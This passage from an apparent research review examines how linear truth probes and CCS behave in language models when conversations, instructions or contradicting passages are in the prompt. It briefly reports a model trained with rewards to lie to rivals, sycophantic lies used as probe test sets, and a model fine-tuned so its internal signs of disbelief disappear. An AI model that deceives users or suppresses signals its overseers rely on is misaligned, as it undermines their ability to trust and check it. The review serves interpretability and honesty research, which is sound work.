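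| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After both conversations, the repaired direction still ranked answers about general facts correctly, but it reversed the ranking for answers about the conversation's topic. In the consciousness conversation, all answers also moved towards the non-factual side, but a uniform shift would not have reversed the order of the two answers. The pattern held in every layer from which the researchers could reliably read factuality, starting around layer 24. The unrepaired direction gave similar results.

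In the toy model's terms, the conversation moved statements about its topic along the truth direction and left "Madrid is in Spain" where it was. A passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome might do the same. The conversations are therefore a better analogy for a knowledge conflict than opposite day, which reverses every answer. It also means that the best evidence for a changed representation comes from content that builds up over a conversation, with no instruction about how to answer.

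Further tests narrowed down what causes the inversion:

- It made little difference whether Gemma had produced the conversation itself or the researchers replayed a script by another model.
- In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about their own consciousness, the margins swung back and forth as the model took each side.
- After the chakra conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticized its own earlier replies, moved the margins on chakras much of the way back, though not above zero.
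- Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, its margins on that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model with its own name becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

Model size may also matter. The 12B version of Gemma 3 had similar but somewhat weaker inversions, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it is worse at following a long conversation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that probes that stay steady in small models will also stay steady in larger ones, and most experiments on source instructions use models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

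The researchers also tried CCS, which uses no labels and so might avoid learning the expected answer. They ran it 100 times at a middle layer and kept the 70 runs that classified held-out general questions with at least 90% accuracy. With no conversation in the prompt, those runs usually did better than chance on the special topics, but after a conversation they often did worse than chance. After a long conversation, CCS was often below chance even on general facts, where the supervised directions still worked, so leaving out the labels made the method less stable without making it more neutral.

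Editing the activations could also have the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers tested this with a different direction, which predicts, just before the answer, whether the model will answer "Yes". With no conversation in the prompt, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to say no to questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, the push worked much as intended with or without the conversation. An experimenter who steers a model toward the truth, or toward its own memory, therefore can't assume that the same edit will work after every prompt.

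These experiments cover only a few conversations, because each needs its own questions. Answers about a model's consciousness are also more open to dispute than answers about the size of the sun. The researchers measured factuality after the answer was already in the text, so their main results can't show that the inverted scores cause the wrong answers. Asking the question could itself have shifted the role the model was playing.

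### Playing a part or expecting an answer

The researchers suggest that Gemma plays whatever role the conversation implies, and that its representations reorganize to fit the role. They don't think it came to believe in chakras. The debate supports their explanation, because a model's knowledge about its own consciousness can hardly change every time the speaker does. The weak effect of fiction also fits, because a story presents its claims as pretense, whereas in the chakra conversation the model has apparently been making the claims itself.

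Role-play can't be the whole explanation, however. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a system prompt made Llama act as Darwin but barely changed its truth scores. A conversation may change them more because it contains the model's own earlier statements on the topic being tested. If so, a single "Only listen to the context" at the top of a prompt should change the truth scores less than a long exchange in which the model has already answered from the document several times.

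The rival explanation is that nothing about the representation of truth changed, because the direction had tracked the expected answer all along. Jayabahu's game shows how complete this confusion can be. The true bit and the required answer are the same with allies but opposite with rivals, so for any probe tested on rivals

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, which it then did every time. On final-layer activations from conversations with rivals, a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the required answer. Taken alone, the 0.006 might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or invert it.

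The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it, whereas a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower has to come from the weights. Probes trained on conversations with allies also don't always follow the required answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, these probes still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

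The opposite day result fits this rival explanation almost perfectly, since a direction trained on both kinds of prompt no longer inverted. The conversation results are harder to explain this way, because the researchers used the repaired direction, which can't simply be a detector of expected answers, and it still inverted.

The rival explanation can be adjusted to cover them. In the opposite day game, the model says the reverse of what it would otherwise accept. Training a probe on the game makes the probe ignore it, but doesn't separate what is true from what the model would accept outside the game, because Gemma accepts the right answer to nearly every general question. After the chakra conversation, the model accepts claims about chakras that it used to reject, so the output of a probe for acceptance would change too. In the table above, accuracy fell sharply on the topics whose margins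 inverted and stayed at 95% on the general facts, whose margins held.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found direct evidence that probes can detect acceptance instead of truth. Lu had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors, saved the activation at the end of each answer, and then asked the model whether it believed that answer. The answers that separate truth from acceptance are the correct ones that the model rejected and the wrong ones that it endorsed.

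Lu first built a direction by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, using no information about what the model believed. He then applied the direction from one subject to the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones. The probability of this ordering ranged from 0.567 to 0.874, whereas it should be below 0.5 for a probe that tracks correctness.

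He then separated the two influences. Let μ_A be the average activation for correct and endorsed answers, μ_B for correct and rejected, μ_C for wrong and endorsed, and μ_D for wrong and rejected. The directions are

W_endorsed = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)],

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)].

Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference an experimenter would find by comparing only cases where correctness and endorsement agree. On the other subject, the endorsement direction predicted the model's endorsement with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

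Lu selected cases in which a model was confident but wrong, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. He also didn't vary a passage or an instruction. But his result makes sense, because a model has no access to the world apart from what it has learned. A direction that helps it judge statements can only reflect the model's own judgement of what is true, including its mistakes.

This brings the two explanations closer together. If a conversation changes what the model accepts, and the direction tracks acceptance, then the probe accurately measures a real change in the model. But it would be wrong to call this a change in how the model represents facts about the world. Those facts may still be readable along another direction, as the secret bit was in Jayabahu's game.

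### What each explanation predicts for Rome

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, tells it to answer from the passage, and scores "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as answers. The table compares the role-play explanation with the simple version of the rival explanation, in which a probe trained on ordinary prompts tracks the expected answer.

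| Test | Role-play | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, passage instruction | Rome overtakes Paris if the model takes the passage's side as its own | Rome overtakes Paris |
| Probe repaired with opposite-day questions, passage instruction | Rome can still overtake Paris | Paris stays ahead |
| Ordinary probe, opinion framing | Little change, because the claim is openly Bob's | Rome overtakes Paris |
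| Either probe, statements about Madrid | No change | No change |

The first test is the easiest to run but the least useful, because both explanations allow "Rome" to score higher. The opinion framing distinguishes them better. When the question is about Bob's opinion, "Rome" is the expected answer, but the model doesn't have to accept the claim as true, just as it doesn't have to accept the premise of a story it writes about the sun.

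The experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the instruction rotates the truth direction for every statement. An ordinary probe would then become less accurate about Madrid as well as the Eiffel Tower. To show that the instruction caused the rotation, the experimenter would have to read the same position in the prompt each time and include a control that replaces the instruction with an irrelevant sentence.

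Answers that violate the instruction could show whether a probe tracks the answer the prompt calls for or the answer the model gives. Jayabahu's experiment couldn't distinguish the two because, with rivals, Gemma always followed the instruction. Violations are common in knowledge conflicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, gave answers from the passage when instructed to use its own knowledge. In those cases, a probe for the required answer should score "Paris" higher, and a probe for what the model accepts as true should score "Rome" higher if the passage has changed what the model accepts.

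## The view that several truth directions coexist

On the coexistence view, a model can simultaneously represent the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as false in the world, true according to the passage and, under the opinion framing, true in Bob's opinion. Which of these a probe finds depends on the probe's training data and on what the prompt makes prominent. Even if a probe's score for "Rome" rises when the instruction changes, the truth about the world may still be readable along another direction.

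### Frodo, triangles and flattery

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of statement to ones that work for a single kind. They argue that a probe trained on one kind of statement may fail on another even if the two kinds share a truth direction, because the probe may have learned a mixture of that direction and one specific to the kind it was trained on. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the two kinds share no truth direction, though researchers often conclude that it does.

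An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose true plain facts have the activation (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3), while in some other setting true statements have (1, −3) and false ones (−1, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true average for plain facts gives a direction proportional to (1, 3). Along that direction, true statements in the other setting score 1 − 9 = −8, below false ones at 8. Pooling the two settings before subtracting gives a direction proportional to (1, 0), along which true statements score above false ones in both settings.

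Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and also worked on the other four.

Nearly all of them failed on two sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first set contains sycophantic lies. The experimenters asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the expert favor the model's original answer. In the second set, each example begins with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Since the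 user has asked for falsehoods, the experimenters labeled the true statements as the lies.

Because of these reversed labels, a probe that tracked truth in the world should have an AUROC near 0 on the second set, and a probe that tracked what the prompt calls for should have one near 1. A value of about 0.55 fits neither. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret because the model's answers are a stock phrase and a letter, such as "(D)", and a probe trained on full sentences may fail on them for that reason alone.

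A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one, about as well as the best probe for that set. Ying and colleagues call what it finds a general truth direction. But this probe scores true statements higher after an ordinary prompt and false ones higher after the request for dishonesty, so it tracks something closer to compliance with the context than to truth in the world. If it worked the same way on a knowledge conflict, it would favor "Rome" when the model is told to answer from the passage.

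The opposite-day experiments on Gemma are better evidence that truth and expectation can coexist, because they showed a separate direction for each in the same model. However, these experiments did not include a passage.

The fictional statements seem closer to statements judged against a passage. Bao and colleagues count truth within a fiction as contextual truthfulness, and probes trained on real-world facts transferred well to it. One direction therefore seems to represent both kinds of truth. However, the model learned about Frodo's journey in training, and nothing else it learned contradicts it, whereas the passage about the Eiffel Tower contradicts what the model learned.

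How much the directions overlap also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, using a separate probe for each. Testing each probe on the other type lowered the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, a single probe trained on both types did at least as well as the separate ones.

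Some of the separation comes from post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. When Ying and colleagues applied probes for all the truth types except ethics to sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Models that follow source instructions have usually had post-training, so results from base models may overstate how well an ordinary truth probe will transfer to a conflict.

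### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes than ordinary cosine similarity. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a probe's weights in the quiet directions barely affect its scores. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, the adjusted similarity of two weight vectors a and b is

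cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and the two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their adjusted cosine is (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, and they rank statements almost identically.

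In Llama-70B, the adjusted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most pairs of probes had ordinary cosines near zero, including the pair for definitional and empirical truth, yet the transferred probe for that pair had an AUROC of 0.99. This may be why an old probe in Poulis and colleagues' experiments kept working on simple facts even though the new one was nearly perpendicular to it.

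### Erasing truth one direction at a time

A probe that works everywhere doesn't rule out narrower directions, because it has no need to use them. To find them, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions. They trained a probe on all types of truth, scaled its weight vector v to length 1, and replaced every activation h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

The new activations contain nothing along v, so the next probe has to find another direction at right angles to v. The experimenters repeated this several times. The accuracy of the first direction they removed ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a set of lies about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across all the sets. After also removing directions that only some types share, they trained probes on one type at a time. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own type but close to chance on the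 others.

A second technique, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use to recognize one type of truth. After the experimenters erased one type and retrained the probes, the probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own statements. They also transferred to some other types but failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. Each pair of types therefore seems to share some directions that other types lack.

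Some of the specific directions may not represent truth. Another language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left spurious patterns. If that model falsified logical statements in a different style from fictional ones, a probe could pick up the style once the shared directions were removed, and the style would look like a truth direction for one type of statement.

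Steering gives some evidence that the model uses them. Ying and colleagues added one direction at a time to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,024 factual questions that had played no part in finding the directions. For each question, they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

where the wrong answer is of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. It made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

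These effects are small, and the comparison favors the specific directions, most of which came from factual statements like those in the test. The general direction also reflected sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Still, a direction can separate true from false in many settings without helping the model choose the true answer. Even if the truth about the Eiffel Tower remains readable under the passage instruction, it may not influence what the model says.

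### What Noor believes about the milk

The opinion framing requires a model to represent what a speaker thinks. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories to look for such a representation in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows each version. When Noor doesn't see the swap, the statement is true in the story but false according to Noor.

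Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on the output of every attention head at the statement's last token, one for truth in the story and one for the character's belief. Probes on many heads could predict what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. For some heads, a single classifier could also distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

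Noor's belief agrees with the story if she saw the swap and disagrees if she didn't. As with opposite day, a linear score built only from the story's truth and a marker for whether she saw the swap can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Heads with accuracy only slightly above 80% are therefore weak evidence of a separate belief representation, especially since searching all of a model's heads will turn up some high accuracies by chance.

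Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads while the model answered questions about what the character believes. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character had seen the change and when the character had not.

| Direction | Mistral: saw it | Mistral: missed it | Mistral: both | DeepSeek-7B: saw it | DeepSeek-7B: missed it | DeepSeek-7B: both |
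|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Toward the character's belief | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from the story's truth | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Toward "believed but false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

In Mistral, strengthening the representation of the character's belief had no effect by itself, perhaps because the representation of what was true in the story outweighed it. The direction for "believed but false", taken from the classifier with four combinations, nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral answered correctly in both versions. In DeepSeek, the same kind of direction reduced errors in one version but increased them in the other, and did no better overall than a random direction. The belief directions clearly affect answers in both models, but they improved the tracking of who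 knows what only in Mistral.

As in the experiment with Alice's cup, both labels come from the text, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model still represents the truth stored in its weights when a passage contradicts it. In the example of Bob and the Eiffel Tower, a researcher would need to test for what is true in the world as well as what Bob believes.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the probing with models that process video, and again found heads from which a linear probe could read a character's belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of belief become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. It also reports that models represent the all-knowing view of a story fairly stably, while their representations of other people's beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, even when the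 change shouldn't matter. If this holds for the opinion framing, a probe for Bob's belief would be less robust than one for truth.

The role-play experiments on Llama-70B suggest a similar separation for beliefs that the model learned in training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a probe that distinguishes falsehoods a historical character would have believed from falsehoods the character would have rejected. The probe's direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, which the paper presents as evidence that endorsement and truth are distinct properties. Ying and colleagues showed that probes with cosines near zero can still rank statements in the same way, so this result is weak support for that conclusion.

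### Alice and the movie reviews

If several truth directions coexist, a method that uses no labels has to select one of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that nothing in such a method ensures that it selects the one that represents the model's knowledge. They mainly criticize CCS, which Burns and colleagues designed to find a direction that is consistent between a statement and its negation.

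Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of a question q, with the value 1 or 0. It could be whether the answer is "yes" in the world, whether it is "yes" according to a passage, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term of the CCS loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. All these properties therefore achieve a perfect loss. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this result for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. For any probe, reversing its two probabilities on any chosen set of questions gives a different classification with the same loss.

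These proofs don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. In practice the method finds whatever is prominent in the activations, so the experimenters tested which properties were prominent. They mostly used Chinchilla-70B, a language model from DeepMind, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

They began with movie reviews, which the probe should sort into positive and negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two standard methods for finding structure in data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also sorted them by the word.

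A speaker's opinion had the same effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, included her randomly assigned opinion that the review was positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Results were similar for yes-no questions about a supplied passage. In a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, the effect appeared only when the experimenters repeated Alice's opinion several times.

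Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the label at the end matched the word in Alice's sentence, rather than a representation of her belief. Another experiment avoids this problem by leaving out her opinion of the test item. Alice sorts texts by topic, but solved examples show her avoiding the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while nearly all stayed accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

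Supervised probes still worked on the same activations, which suggests that the labels determine whether a probe finds the truth or Alice's opinion. The coexistence view predicts this. However, Farquhar and colleagues report the supervised probes' accuracy on the data used to train them, so that accuracy may partly reflect overfitting.

The prompt template matters even when it doesn't include a character. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the label-free methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal answers about the real world. The differences were less systematic in other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should not affect a method that detects knowledge, and that there is no principled way to choose the right template.

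Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have the same weakness. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. A person's beliefs are mostly consistent, so adding more rules of logic won't necessarily separate them from the model's own knowledge. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably too many.

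A source instruction could affect these methods the same way the prompts about Alice do. The request for literal answers about the real world resembles an own-knowledge instruction, and Alice's anti-capitalist examples resemble the opinion framing. Under the passage instruction, agreement with the passage might become the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question. CCS would then detect agreement with the passage, even if real-world truth was still as readable as before.

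If every passage in the experiment contradicts the facts, sorting statements by world knowledge gives the same two groups as sorting them by the passage, so the experimenter can't tell which kind of truth the direction found with CCS tracks. The experimenter also needs passages that agree with the facts.

### What the view forbids

The main objection to the view that several truth directions coexist is that it can explain almost any result. If a probe's scores stay the same under a new instruction, supporters can say the probe found the direction for truth in the world. If the scores invert, they can say it found the direction for truth according to the passage, and if the scores become useless, they can say its direction was specific to the old prompt. Ying and colleagues say that claims of separate truth directions and claims of a general one can both be correct. That may well be right,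 but each additional direction makes the view harder to test.

The view is wrong if, under the passage instruction, probes refitted with real-world truth labels can't separate true from false statements about the contradicted facts at any layer or token. If the passage's truth and the world's truth coexist in the model, some probe must be able to find the world's truth. A failure at every layer and token would be expected if the passage had replaced the model's representation of those facts.

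Several shortcuts could make the world's truth seem to survive:

- A probe may read a token that comes before the passage or the instruction.
- If all the passages contradict the facts, a probe can succeed by reading the passage's truth backwards. The test needs passages that agree with the facts as well.
- A probe may only detect that "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" go together. Negated statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome", would expose this.
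- A probe may memorize its training examples, so the test statements should concern different facts.

The experimenter should also keep only facts that the model has learned, and check that the same kind of probe works on them without the passage. Even then, if the probe failed at every layer and token, that would rule out only a linear representation of what is true in the world.

Removing the passage and checking that the model answers "Paris" again doesn't show whether the passage had replaced the truth in the activations or only coexisted with it. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model should return to its answer from memory in either case.

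The coexistence view allows any single direction to fail, so Gemma's inverted scores after the chakra conversation don't refute it. A stricter test would refit the probe on statements about chakras after the conversation.

Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model to accept false facts in its prompt, and their result comes closer to what this view rules out. With the training settings they chose, the model was no more likely than the original to assert the false facts when the prompt didn't contain them, so it had apparently kept the correct ones. Yet its internal signs of disbelief almost disappeared when a false fact appeared between the special markers used in training. These signs were stronger when the same fact appeared in the system prompt without the markers, but still weaker than in the original model. The markers may have suppressed the model's representation of the real fact, or only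 the signal that the prompt contradicts it. A truth probe refitted on the marked prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

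## Separating the effect of the passage from the effect of the instruction

Suppose a truth probe scores "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true when the prompt contains a passage in which the tower is in Rome and the instruction "Only listen to the context". The instruction may have raised the score, but the passage could have raised it alone. To isolate the instruction's effect, an experimenter has to compare this score with the score for a prompt that contains the same passage but no instruction about which source to use.

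### Premises that come before a statement

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measures how the truth score of one statement, the hypothesis, changes with the related statements before it, the premises. The prompts don't tell the model whether to answer from the premises or from world knowledge. Some are based on school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the hypothesis gives one of the two months as the answer. Other prompts describe a picture that the model can't see ("Four children are playing in some water") and follow the description with a claim ("The children are wet").

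Each premise ends in "is correct" or "is incorrect". A model could accept this label, so that a supporting premise marked incorrect no longer supports the hypothesis. Or it could rely on its own belief about the premise. A model that has learned where New York is would then ignore the word "incorrect" and give the hypothesis the same score with either label. A passage instruction in effect asks for the first behavior and an own-knowledge instruction for the second, so it matters which one a model follows by default.

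The hypothesis also ends in "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads both versions. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the two, the combined score is

p(h) = ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺).

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75. Let p(h; q⁺) be the score after affirmed premises and p(h; q⁻) the score after negated ones. The premise effect is PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h), and two error scores compare it with the effect of negation:

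E3 = max[(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0],

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|.

E3 is high when a premise keeps its effect despite being labelled "incorrect", which is an error for a model that accepts what the prompt says. E4 is high when that label changes the premise's effect, which is an error for a model that relies on its own belief. If a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.9 after an affirmed premise and 0.6 after a negated one, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75. Both errors can be zero only if the premises have no effect.

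Two more scores measure the size of the effect of text that should not matter, as a multiple of PE. E1 uses strings of random letters in place of the premises, and E2 uses unrelated statements. The table shows the logistic regression probes for Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, at the layer where each was most accurate. The probabilities are averages for hypotheses that the premises support. Those for contradicted hypotheses are roughly a mirror image.

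| Prompts and model | Premises in probe's training data | Layer | Affirmed premises | Negated premises | E3 | E1 (random letters) | E2 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 7B | No | 16 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, 7B | Yes | 18 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Science, 13B | No | 17 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Science, 13B | Yes | 17 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
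| Pictures, 7B | No | 15 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pictures, 7B | Yes | 21 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pictures, 13B | No | 23 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Pictures, 13B | Yes | 17 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Premises changed the scores even for probes trained without them. Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer where a probe is accurate but its scores don't depend on the premises, and found none. In the 13B model, the probe trained on bare science questions is only 63% accurate at layer 9 and gives supported hypotheses an average score of only 0.56. At layer 17, its accuracy is 93% and the average score is 0.70. Accuracy and sensitivity to context seem to increase together, at least along these directions.

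With probes trained on premises, negation removed nearly all of the premise's effect on science questions but only 10 to 20% of it for pictures. This is odd because a model that relies on its own beliefs should ignore the word "incorrect" for science facts, which it may have learned, and respond to it for pictures, which it knows about only from the prompt. Perhaps the probe was reacting partly to shared subject matter, since a claim about wet children fits a sentence about children in water whether or not the prompt labels that sentence incorrect. The picture dataset also has a known flaw, in that the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label.

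The picture result suggests that, in knowledge conflicts, calling the passage misleading and telling the model to answer from its own knowledge may leave most of the passage's effect on truth scores in place.

The E1 and E2 columns matter even more for experimental design because, for most probes trained on bare statements, random letters or an unrelated sentence changed the score about as much as the real premise did. In the 13B model, random letters had nearly twice the premise's effect on science questions. These scores ignore the direction of the change, so the irrelevant text did not necessarily act as support. Still, comparing a prompt that has a passage with one that has none measures the effect of adding text as well as the effect of the passage's content.

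Instruction tuning also seems to change how a model uses premises. In the open model OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise, mainly in later layers. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even ones it would otherwise represent as false. If so, passages will have larger effects than they do in base models when people give source instructions to chat models.

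### Moving the premise along the truth direction

These results show that a hypothesis's score changes with the premises, but they don't show whether the premise's own position along the truth direction affects that score. To test this, Schouten and colleagues kept the text the same and edited the activations of Llama-2-13B. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" after each premise, and at the full stop that follows it, towards the false side by the distance between the average true and the average false statement. They then scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

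After the edit, supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. If the edit had only carried over into later tokens, both would have moved in the same direction, so the model seems to use the premise's position when it places the hypothesis. The largest change was about ten percentage points, whereas writing "incorrect" after the premises lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by 28 points on one of these probes, from 0.86 to 0.58. The premise's position is therefore probably one of several ways it affects the hypothesis.

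There is some evidence that the direction still affects answers after misleading text. When Ravfogel and colleagues put false sentences in front of a statement, pushing Llama-3-8B's activations towards the true side tended to make the correct completion more likely.

If a passage about the Eiffel Tower works the same way, the size of an instruction's effect could depend on where it appears in the prompt. Putting "Ignore the context" before the passage could stop the model from placing the passage's sentences on the true side at all. If the instruction comes after the passage, it could only change how later tokens use the activations already computed for those sentences.

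### How far a passage turns the vector

In the experiments by Schouten and colleagues, the premises mostly agree with what a model could have learned. Adarsh and colleagues included passages written to contradict it. They showed four instruction-tuned models a claim and told them either to support or to refute it, with and without a passage. Their truth vector for a claim is

v = a_true − a_false,

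where a_true and a_false are the activations at the prompt's last token, just before the correct and the incorrect response. With v_c for the vector with a passage and v_n for the one without, the two measures are

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)] and relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖².

If a passage does not change the vector, the angle is 0 degrees and the relative magnitude is 1. Relative magnitude is a ratio of squared lengths, so a value of 1.20 means the vector is about 10% longer.

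The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers of all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it began to fall around layer 9 and reached its lowest point near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it reached its lowest point in layers 20 to 25. It never fell to zero. In the layers after the lowest point, the angle mostly stayed level, but with contradicting passages it rose again in every model except SmolLM3.

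As a control, Adarsh and colleagues used five kinds of irrelevant text, from random letters to passages about other claims. The table gives final-layer results for ConflictQA, which pairs questions with passages that support or contradict a model's memory. Angles are in degrees, and each range covers the five kinds of irrelevant text. The gap is the figure for contradicting passages minus the figure for agreeing passages, calculated separately for each kind of irrelevant text.

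| Model | Contradicting minus irrelevant | Agreeing minus irrelevant | Gap | Relative magnitude: contradicting | Relative magnitude: agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 | 19.7 to 25.7 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 11.3 to 14.4 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 | 7.5 to 14.0 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

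The gap estimates how much further a contradicting passage turns the vector than an agreeing one, assuming that irrelevant text turns it equally in both sets. This assumption is only roughly safe, because contradicting passages average 82 words and agreeing ones 51, and most of the irrelevant texts match those lengths. Agreeing passages increased the vector's magnitude more than contradicting ones did in three of the four models, so the paper's general statement that conflict produces larger geometric changes holds for the angle but not for the magnitude.

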